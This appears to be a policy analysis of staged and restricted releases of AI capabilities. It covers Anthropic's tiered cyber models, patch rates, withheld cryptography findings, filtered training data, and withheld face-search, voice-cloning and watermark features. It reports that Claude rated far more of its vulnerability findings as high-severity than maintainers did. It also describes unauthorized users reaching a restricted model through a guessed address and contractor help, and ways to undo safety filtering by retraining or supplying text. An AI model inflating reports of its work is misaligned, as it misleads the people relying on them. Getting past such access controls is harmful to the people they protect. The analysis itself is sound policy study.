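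Anthropic expanded Glasswing quickly, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries on June 2, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, 63 days after announcing the restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. At the same time, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This split has lasted, apart from a suspension that the US government directed.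 The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The split lets the public use the model's other abilities without waiting for a decision about its most dangerous ones. But the defender-first window lasts only as long as the safeguards on Fable hold. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public models block most cybersecurity work, which hinders defenders outside the program.

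In October, Anthropic tried to reduce that drawback by merging Glasswing with a second program for security professionals. *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (CNA) and *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) describe the three resulting tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | What Anthropic still limits |
|---|---|---|---|
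| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators of any size, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking of flaws | Most offensive work |
| Red Team | Organizations only | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses | Ransomware, damage to physical systems |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government, including existing Glasswing members | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank-transfer networks | Very little |

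Anthropic tested the boundaries with 50 simulated offensive operations. The public model's safeguards stopped every one at the first request, and the Defense tier's safeguards stopped 46. The Red Team tier's stopped none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The tiers therefore differ in practice, but the test did not measure how well they would resist a skilled attacker who tried to get around the blocks or used a stolen account.

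To monitor use of Mythos, Anthropic by default keeps what users send for 30 days. It has also announced a system that would run its monitoring checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This could be very useful to a defender in Hugging Face's position, who needs to analyze stolen passwords without sending them to another company.

OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, and in February 2026 opened a pilot program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave participants especially powerful models for defensive work and $10 million in credits. In April OpenAI was reportedly preparing another cybersecurity model for a small group of companies, and it was unclear whether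 the public would ever get access. OpenAI has used trusted access for GPT-5.4-Cyber, its security model, and GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. An April 2026 TIME article treated GPT-Rosalind and Mythos as examples of a wider trend toward restricted access and raised the question of who should govern it, according to a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).

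The order of the stages affects who is harmed by a mistake. If a developer starts with a public release and later adds privileges for vetted users, weak safeguards put everyone at risk from the first day. Starting with a closed model avoids this, but defenders the developer did not choose have to wait for access.

### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window succeeds only if defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey, whose model of delay supplied the adversaries' substitution rate λ_S, gives a formula for the probability that defenders do so. Let μ be the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, so that they take 1/μ years on average, and let τ be the window's length in years.

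The probability density for defenders deploying at time t is μe^(−μt). The chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S t). Commey assumes that the two waits are independent, so the chance of success comes from multiplying these terms and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end:

∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ + λ_S)t) dt = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ_S) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The term in parentheses is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

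| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Three-month window | Six-month window | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (μ = 2) | About 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 35% | 52% | 68% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 4 months (λ_S = 3) | 29% | 37% | 40% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | About 13 months (λ_S = 0.95) | 10% | 18% | 34% |

These rates are only illustrations. Commey's own baseline sets μ at 2.5, which gives 42% for three months and 60% for six.

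Each month added to the window helps less than the one before. With the values in the top row, extending the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 52% to 64%. Keeping it at six months and doubling the speed of deployment raises the chance to 74%. A developer may therefore do better to spend money on repairs than to prolong the restriction.

The formula gives the chance of success for one typical deployment. If defenders have many flaws to repair, each with its own random wait, that chance is also the share of flaws they can expect to repair in time. A window with a 52% chance of success would leave about half of the flaws open, and an attacker may need only one of them.

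Commey also compared a window followed by public weights with the other release policies. It was best in 31.3% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, but its lead was negligible in nearly a fifth of those. The head start is worth less when adversaries find substitutes faster, and if it is the only benefit of waiting, the best window length shrinks toward zero as they speed up.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

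Glasswing offers some evidence about how quickly defenders deploy protection, in three counts that cover different flaws. The earliest, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), comes from the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The next comes from a survey of partners, which CNA reported together with Anthropic's later scanning results. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds the number of patches and notes that only 33 organizations supplied data. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck made the last count from Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

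| Count | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source scan, to May 22 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | Many maintainers had only just received the reports |
| Partner survey and Anthropic's scans, April to October | About 135,000 verified | Over 9,300 | Fewer than half of the partners said how many they had fixed |
| Public ledger, November 2 | 37,966 candidates | 217 | Most candidates await human review, and the ledger may miss fixes |

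The ledger gives a better idea than the survey of what happens to flaws in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 4,866 unique flaws that maintainers had received but not marked fixed. With the 217 fixes, this means maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they received. Dividing fixes by findings in the survey would give about 7%, but that figure would be misleading because many partners left out their fixes.

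The true share is probably higher. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in September, when its ledger listed 202. Many of the reports were also recent. But with μ at 2, defenders would have had 69% of their protections in place after seven months. Open-source maintainers would still be far below 69% even if the ledger's figure were doubled or tripled.

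In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: its reports were new, it was probably missing some fixes, and maintainers had more work than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Six months later, the first reason is weaker, at least for the flaws reported by May, and the last is stronger. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total between September and November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

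Poor reports add to maintainers' workload. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. He confirmed six, all of low severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. A volunteer who trusts Claude's ratings could easily spend time on the wrong repairs.

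Companies that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Glasswing's head start seems to have helped well-staffed software makers but done little for the volunteers whose code many of them use. A patch also protects users only after they install it, and none of the three counts measures installation.

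Attackers have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. That might mean the restriction worked, but Todd cites VulnCheck figures showing that attackers exploit flaws found by AI about as rarely as other flaws, which may be because they have easier ways to break into systems.

### How staged releases fail

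Unauthorized users can gain access to a restricted model. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones, and a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access more than two weeks after the launch, though it had reportedly not attacked anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

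These users seem to have been curious rather than hostile, but a hostile group could have taken the same route. Warning signs include accounts that don't belong to an approved project, contractors with weaker controls than the developer's, and a developer that learns of a breach from a journalist.

Commey's formula for the window leaves out leaks from chosen recipients, but they are easy to include because the rates of separate routes to a substitute add together. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient leaks to a serious adversary at a rate of 0.5% a year. With μ at 2, fifty recipients would raise λ_S from 0.95 to 1.2 and lower the chance that a six-month window works from 52% to 50%. Two hundred recipients would raise λ_S to 1.95 and lower the chance to 44%. The larger group also protects more software, so the extra risk may be worthwhile, but a developer should require better security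 as the group grows.

A stage may also have no exit criterion. On June 2 Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and on June 9 it released Fable 5. It may have finished the safeguards that week, but it had not named a test they had to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its standard or changed it. A missed report is another sign. Anthropic published its first results in May, well within the promised 90 days, but the security company Brinqa wrote that the full 90-day report had not appeared by the Black Hat security conference in August.

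Developers can avoid this by publishing the test, a date for reviewing the decision and the events that would make them restrict access again. If they intend vetted access to be permanent, as it may be for Mythos, they should say so instead of calling it a stage.

Commercial interests can influence who gets access first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and participants could use the model through all three companies' cloud services. The three also run software that much of the world depends on, so their inclusion is easy to defend on security grounds. Anthropic gave a clearer criterion in June, when it said that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An assessor should look for a criterion like this, and then for important defenders who meet it but were not given access. The assessor should also consider fees.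 Punto Informatico reports that even the Defense tier requires a subscription, which a regional hospital can probably afford but an unpaid maintainer may not want to buy.

Finally, patches may never ship. Two signs of this are that findings keep growing while the number of fixes stays nearly flat, and that duplicates increase. Duplicates on Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Each one is a flaw that somebody else had also found, and the next person to find such a flaw might be an attacker.

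Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organizations that could not otherwise deploy a fix. Anthropic's initial budget favored access to the model, with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, so the comparison exaggerates the imbalance. But credits don't pay a maintainer to check a report, and according to Anthropic, human review is what delays the repairs.

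## Withholding hazardous data and research findings

The five questions for deciding whether to release a model apply to datasets and research findings too. For these, the developer should also ask whether the danger comes from the individual items or from the collection, and whether anyone could remove the danger if they learned of it before publication.

Even a collection of public documents can be hazardous, because someone has already done the work of finding and sorting them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMDP, a set of documents and test questions related to weapons of mass destruction, cost over $200,000 to make. Its makers share the biology documents only with researchers who apply for them.

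How long a developer should wait before publishing depends partly on whether anyone can remove the danger. A short delay may be enough if a software maker can write a patch. But if nobody can do anything, a delay only postpones the harm, and the developer has to choose between publishing the finding and withholding it indefinitely.

Authors should also withhold as little as possible. They can often report a weakness and its severity without publishing working attack code. For anything still too dangerous to publish, they have four main alternatives, which they can combine.

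| Alternative | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data out of training | The developer wants to publish a model without one particular ability | The data still exist elsewhere, and the model is worse at legitimate work on the subject |
| Controlled access, as genomics archives use for some patients' data | Researchers need the data themselves | Approved users can leak them |
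| Delayed publication | Protection will probably be ready by a known date | Somebody else may make the same discovery first |
| Private disclosure | A particular person or company can fix the problem | The recipient may do nothing, or may leak the finding |

### Leaving data out of training

Evo 2, a 2025 model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on DNA sequences and can predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) from the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They published the weights, code and training data, so anyone can inspect the data to confirm the exclusion. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 a poor tool for studying the excluded viruses, even for vaccine development.

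Later training on excluded data can partly undo the exclusion, so an exclusion is more useful the more training it takes to undo. O'Brien and colleagues measured how much it takes for language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied what they removed from the training text.

The researchers targeted "proxy" knowledge and did not work with actual weapons information. Proxy knowledge is close to the dangerous subject but fairly harmless in itself, such as laboratory techniques for modifying viruses. A language model listed key terms from WMDP's 24,453 biology documents, and software then flagged training documents that contained two or more of the terms.

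In the stronger version of the filter, the researchers dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker version treated the main phase the same way, but in the final phase a second program read the flagged documents and kept those that contained only ordinary biology. This reduced the share removed in that phase to about 5%. Running the second program took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

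The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them.

The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no overall loss of ability outside biology.

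Filtering had the clearest advantage when the researchers tried to teach the models the removed knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Further training on even ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard of this kind, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

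### The limits of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues found that they could get around their own filter by giving a filtered model the summary of a biology paper, which let it answer questions about the paper well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. They point out that a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is less reassuring about a much more capable model, which could combine many papers into a plan that the reader could not have made alone.

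The experiment used small models that were not competitive with others of their size and had no training in following instructions. Multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out laboratory work, and a stronger attack might recover more than the researchers did. They also warn that filtering does not seem to prevent general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, that don't depend on a small set of precise facts. They tried to go further by training the model on false biology, but this did not work and often raised its score on the hazardous questions.

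Ten thousand steps is also not much protection in absolute terms, because the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble getting good training data than running the extra steps. If so, anyone who publishes a well-organized hazardous dataset weakens every open model that relies on filtering. The researchers released their models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered training text.

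A hosted model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. The researchers suggest that a host could train a model without the hazardous material and connect it to a database of that material only when serving trusted users. A trusted virologist could then get help that an anonymous customer could not, and the host could withdraw the database without retraining the model.

### Grading biological data

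Each developer decides whether to filter. Restricting the data themselves would also affect developers who don't filter, provided that the data were not already public. A 2026 proposal takes this approach with five biosecurity data levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

Most biological data would be at level 0 and remain open. The higher levels are for data that could teach a model to predict or design dangerous properties in viruses, and controls would tighten as the danger increases. The most sensitive data include experimental results that connect changes in a virus to how easily it spreads or how ill it makes people. Vetted researchers would work with such data in secure computing environments instead of downloading them.

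Someone would have to enforce the levels. Funders could make compliance a condition of grants, journals could require it of authors, and data archives could refuse to post restricted data openly. A company that pays for its own experiments and keeps the results in its own archive can ignore all three, so only a law would bind it. Even a law would do little about data that people have already copied, or about a laboratory in a country without such a law.

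Somebody also has to assign the level. If it is too low, the data cannot be recalled once they are released. If it is too high, researchers who track outbreaks or design vaccines have to wait for approval. A reviewer can later lower a level that was set too high, which is a reason to start high in doubtful cases, provided that researchers can appeal and get a quick answer.

### When AI found weaknesses in encryption

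A mathematical discovery is harder to control than a dataset, because others can make the same discovery without access to anything secret. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on July 28, 2026, describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview developed against cryptographic methods.

One attack was against HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a US government process to choose signatures that could withstand quantum computers. For HAWK's smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

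The other attack targeted a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. But an attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen inputs, which is impossible in practice.

Neither attack threatened a system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Anthropic still told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners. The designers withdrew HAWK from the selection process the day after publication, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. This was a good outcome because the weakness became known before anyone depended on the scheme. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate practical consequences.

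VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies and the US government had been discussing such discoveries privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

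The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted any such work confined to small teams that coordinated closely with the NSA. Small teams would keep finding weaknesses, which a full pause would prevent, but fewer people could leak the results.

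On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

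Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings on cryptographic weaknesses and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in testing, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took their statement as apparent confirmation that it was continuing.

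The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Much of cryptography's strength comes from decades of open attempts to break it. Goldwasser also argues that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

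OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate discoveries support this argument by showing that more than one laboratory can find such weaknesses. The argument is less convincing about theft, because an adversary can't steal a discovery that nobody has made, and VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. But a pause would also leave defenders without a warning. Confining the research to small, well-guarded teams seems better, since it preserves the warning and gives thieves fewer targets.

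### Coordinated disclosure without a quick fix

Software security has an established procedure for dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details once a patch is out or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to release a patch. Without a deadline, the maker would have less reason to hurry and could leave users unknowingly exposed for years.

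HAWK fitted this procedure fairly well because its designers were known, they heard about the problem before the public did, and withdrawing the scheme removed the danger. For the weaknesses in the December statement, replacements exist in the post-quantum standards, but no single maker can send them to everyone as a patch. Each bank, government office and software company has to find where it uses the old methods and replace them.

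Migrating to post-quantum cryptography will take years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that some devices will need new hardware, and that UK guidance asks large organizations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for the first half of 2027 for their own systems. Migration also can't protect encrypted data that attackers have already copied in the hope of reading it later.

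A 90-day deadline could therefore make attack methods public years before most users were safe. But OpenAI and Anthropic's statement contains no date for publishing their methods or even for reconsidering whether to withhold them. A fixed review date would be a reasonable compromise. The companies could publish in advance what they would consider then, such as how many important systems had moved to the new standards and whether other researchers had found the same weaknesses.

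Efforts to protect users can also reveal part of a withheld finding. Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic standard, the day after the US government's public warning. Whatever the companies' reasons, someone searching for the weakness might take the move as a hint about where to look. A developer that withholds a finding while urging people to protect themselves should expect it to stay secret only for a limited time.

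### Checking a finding that stays secret

The most serious objection to withholding findings is that they may be wrong and outsiders cannot check them. Mythos Preview took about a week to develop its attack on weakened AES, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If a company exaggerates a secret weakness, other organizations may waste money treating it as an emergency, and if it understates one, they may replace their systems too slowly.

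Government reviewers can check the work, but they have their own interests. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from a weakness that others don't fix. In this case it urged a faster migration, which is some evidence that it was not trying to preserve the weakness.

The usual reply is that independent experts can check a finding privately before publication. Anthropic did this with a separate set of four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. According to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, it shared the work with outside cryptographers on November 16 and published it on November 30. More than 20 cryptographers, calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the main attack fell far short of breaking current standards. In NPR's *Anthropic has found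 a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), reviewers explained that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) praises the review group and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The episode partly supports this. The reviewers corrected the alarming rumors, and other researchers could check the reviewers' work because the papers came out two weeks after the review began.

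But the reviewers' involvement did not keep the work secret. By November 26, *Nature* was reporting on a rumored breakthrough, and speculation soon turned to RSA-2048, a common encryption method that the papers did not break. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of one paper's title, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning. Mowshowitz quotes Elliot Glazer, who blamed Anthropic and everyone who had kept the secret for causing unnecessary panic. Knodel puts more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the papers.

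Private review also has less value when nothing is published afterwards. No independent group has published an assessment of the weaknesses described in the December statement. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. The public therefore does not depend entirely on the companies' word, but it still cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

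A developer can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing the method. Outsiders choose a secret key, give the developer only what a real attacker would have, and see whether the developer can recover the key. Anthropic says it can verify its attack on a weakened version of the LEA cipher in a similar way, by choosing a random key and recovering it within hours. This would not work for an attack that is too slow to run, such as the one on AES.

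Even then, the developer can disclose more than a bare warning. The review group asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recommends short, dated statements that separate what is known from what remains confidential and tell people what they need to do. A developer could publish such a statement on the day it decides to withhold a finding and update it at each review.

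The same approach would help with training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they measured success. A developer could publish the categories and amounts of text it removed, along with test results for models trained with and without the filter. Outsiders could then judge whether the filter worked, and an attacker would still have to find the missing documents.

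## Holding back a product feature

When a company withholds a feature, the capability behind it is often already in use in another form. Facebook used face recognition for years to help people tag friends in photos, but it did not give the public a way to identify strangers. Because most of the development is done, a company can release the feature with a software update. It can also withdraw a feature after launch, which makes a trial release less risky than publishing model weights.

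Users also notice when a feature is missing. Few people know what an unreleased model could have done for them, but a customer who can't clone a voice with one product can look for another that can. A company that holds back a feature can therefore lose customers from the start.

### Face search

Face search takes a photograph of a stranger and finds their name or other pictures of them. Google's chairman said in 2011 that the company had held back such a tool because people could use it "in a very bad way", according to a New York Times story that OpEdNews (2020) excerpted. Facebook reportedly built a face search app for its staff. A source told Business Insider that in 2016 employees could download a test version that identified anyone the network had enough data on. The source said Facebook later limited it to identifying the user's friends. Facebook denied that the app could ever identify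 strangers outside the company.

Kashmir Hill, the journalist who brought the startup Clearview AI to public attention, told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that technology companies had all agreed nobody should build an app that identifies a stranger from a photo. This was a custom that no contract or law required, and not everyone followed it. Boykis notes that a Russian company had offered face search on social-network photos for years before Clearview became known.

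By January 2020 Clearview had collected more than 3 billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites. Facebook could hold back its own feature, but its users' photos helped Clearview build one. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* reports that US tax investigators bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview in March 2026, less than two years after telling auditors they had no plans to use such technology.

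The larger companies did not immediately abandon their restraint after Clearview succeeded. Facebook became stricter in 2021, when it shut down face recognition for photo tagging and said it would delete more than a billion face templates.

Its parent company, Meta, later reconsidered. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report on a feature that would let wearers of Meta's glasses identify people. In an internal document from May 2025, Meta planned to offer it first at a conference for blind people, who could benefit greatly from knowing who is in front of them. The document also proposed launching "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns. This suggests that Meta expected criticism to be a serious obstacle.

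In June 2026 WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put much of a face-recognition system into its phone app while publicly saying it was still thinking the feature through. The code could turn a face into a biometric signature and compare it with a database on the user's phone. It also included a place to store the faces of people it didn't recognize, who would have had no chance to refuse. Meta called the feature "purely exploratory". The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that the app was on more than 50 million phones, that the code had been there since January, and that Meta removed nearly all of it a day after WIRED's story.

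Meta still had not launched facial recognition for its smart glasses by September, when a group of parents and children sued over photos they believe the company used to develop it. Meta replied that it had shipped nothing to consumers and had made no final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026).

Meta has held back so far, but it has considered a much weaker version of the old custom. It reportedly ruled out unrestricted lookups but considered letting wearers identify people with public accounts on services such as Instagram, many of whom would still be strangers to them.

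### Voice cloning

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company developed it in late 2022 and used it in products with a fixed set of voices made with professional actors. In March 2024 it announced that it was testing custom voices with a few partners but would not release them widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explained that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year. Fortune (2024) reported that authorities in New Hampshire were then investigating automated calls that had imitated President Biden's voice before the state's primary.

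OpenAI hoped that the preview would give other people time to prepare. It urged banks, for example, to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Meanwhile, the partners could use the tool if the original speaker consented and listeners knew that the voice was artificial. Because OpenAI had not banned all use, doctors were able to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, working from a video she had recorded for a school project.

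Other companies were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI made its announcement. A year later, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies had not taken basic steps to prevent unauthorized cloning. According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed. A fifth company, Resemble AI, required customers to record the voice live, but the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. By 2026, the AI company xAI was also offering voice cloning, from clips of up to 120 seconds.

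OpenAI relaxed its restriction slowly. BGR noted that the company still had not released Voice Engine to the public more than a year after announcing it. In the table below, the early steps come from OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), and the later ones come from Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025) and the company's current documentation.

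| Date | What OpenAI offered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Preset voices in ChatGPT | ChatGPT users |
| November 2023 | Six preset voices for other companies' software | Developers |
| March 2024 | Cloned voices | A small group of partners |
| December 2025 | Cloned voices, with what OpenAI called broader access | Eligible customers, on application |
| October 2026 | Cloned voices | Eligible customers, on application |
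| October 2026 | New voices made from a written description | All developers who use its API |

OpenAI now requires customers who want to clone a voice to supply two recordings of the same person. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence of consent, and the other provides the voice to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if the voices don't match. This is much stricter than a tick box, although an impostor might be able to fake the sentence of consent with a rival's product. OpenAI also selects its customers, which provides some protection against that.

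OpenAI has replaced its limited preview of voice cloning with a form of trusted access. The restriction probably didn't stop many determined fraudsters, who could buy a similar tool elsewhere. It may have done more to prevent casual misuse, since OpenAI did not offer voice cloning to every ChatGPT user.

### OpenAI's text watermark

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model usually has several plausible next words, and the watermark slightly favors some of them in a way that a matching detector can recognize. The Decoder (2024), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that OpenAI had discussed such a tool internally for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. According to Search Engine Journal, internal documents described it as 99.9% effective. OpenAI had wanted 99.9% accuracy from a detector for GPT-2, though the two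 figures may not measure the same thing.

OpenAI had technical reasons to hesitate. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a statement in which the company said the watermark usually survived paraphrasing but was less robust against translation. Having another model reword the text could also defeat the detector, and a student who wanted to cheat could learn to do either.

Another concern was that a detection tool would be unreliable and lead to false accusations. In an OpenAI survey, 69% of ChatGPT users expected this, according to Digital Trends. An earlier OpenAI detector, which the company withdrew in 2023, had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Even a better detector that wrongly flagged only one honest essay in a thousand would produce 1,000 false accusations for every million honest essays.

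The company also had a commercial reason. Almost 30% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use the service less if it added a watermark. In a separate survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to the Wall Street Journal passage that Willison (2024) quotes. The difference is understandable, because a watermark mostly helps teachers and readers but marks the text of OpenAI's customers.

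Survey answers predict behavior imperfectly, and people who would use ChatGPT less would not necessarily leave it. But ChatGPT would probably lose the most use if it alone had a watermark, because users could switch to a rival without one. Two companies could therefore each refuse to go first even if both wanted watermarks to be universal. Google, however, began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024.

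OpenAI said only that it was still considering the watermark while researching alternatives, though some headlines that year announced that it had scrapped its plan. It is unclear whether the company has since adopted a watermark, and outsiders can't easily tell from the text without the detector.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the watermark is weaker evidence than the other two cases about whether companies will give up something valuable to prevent harm. Google, Facebook and OpenAI gave up products they could have sold when they held back face search and voice cloning. Withholding the watermark let OpenAI avoid a possible loss of users, so it might have made the same decision without any concern about false accusations.

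### Companion chat for minors

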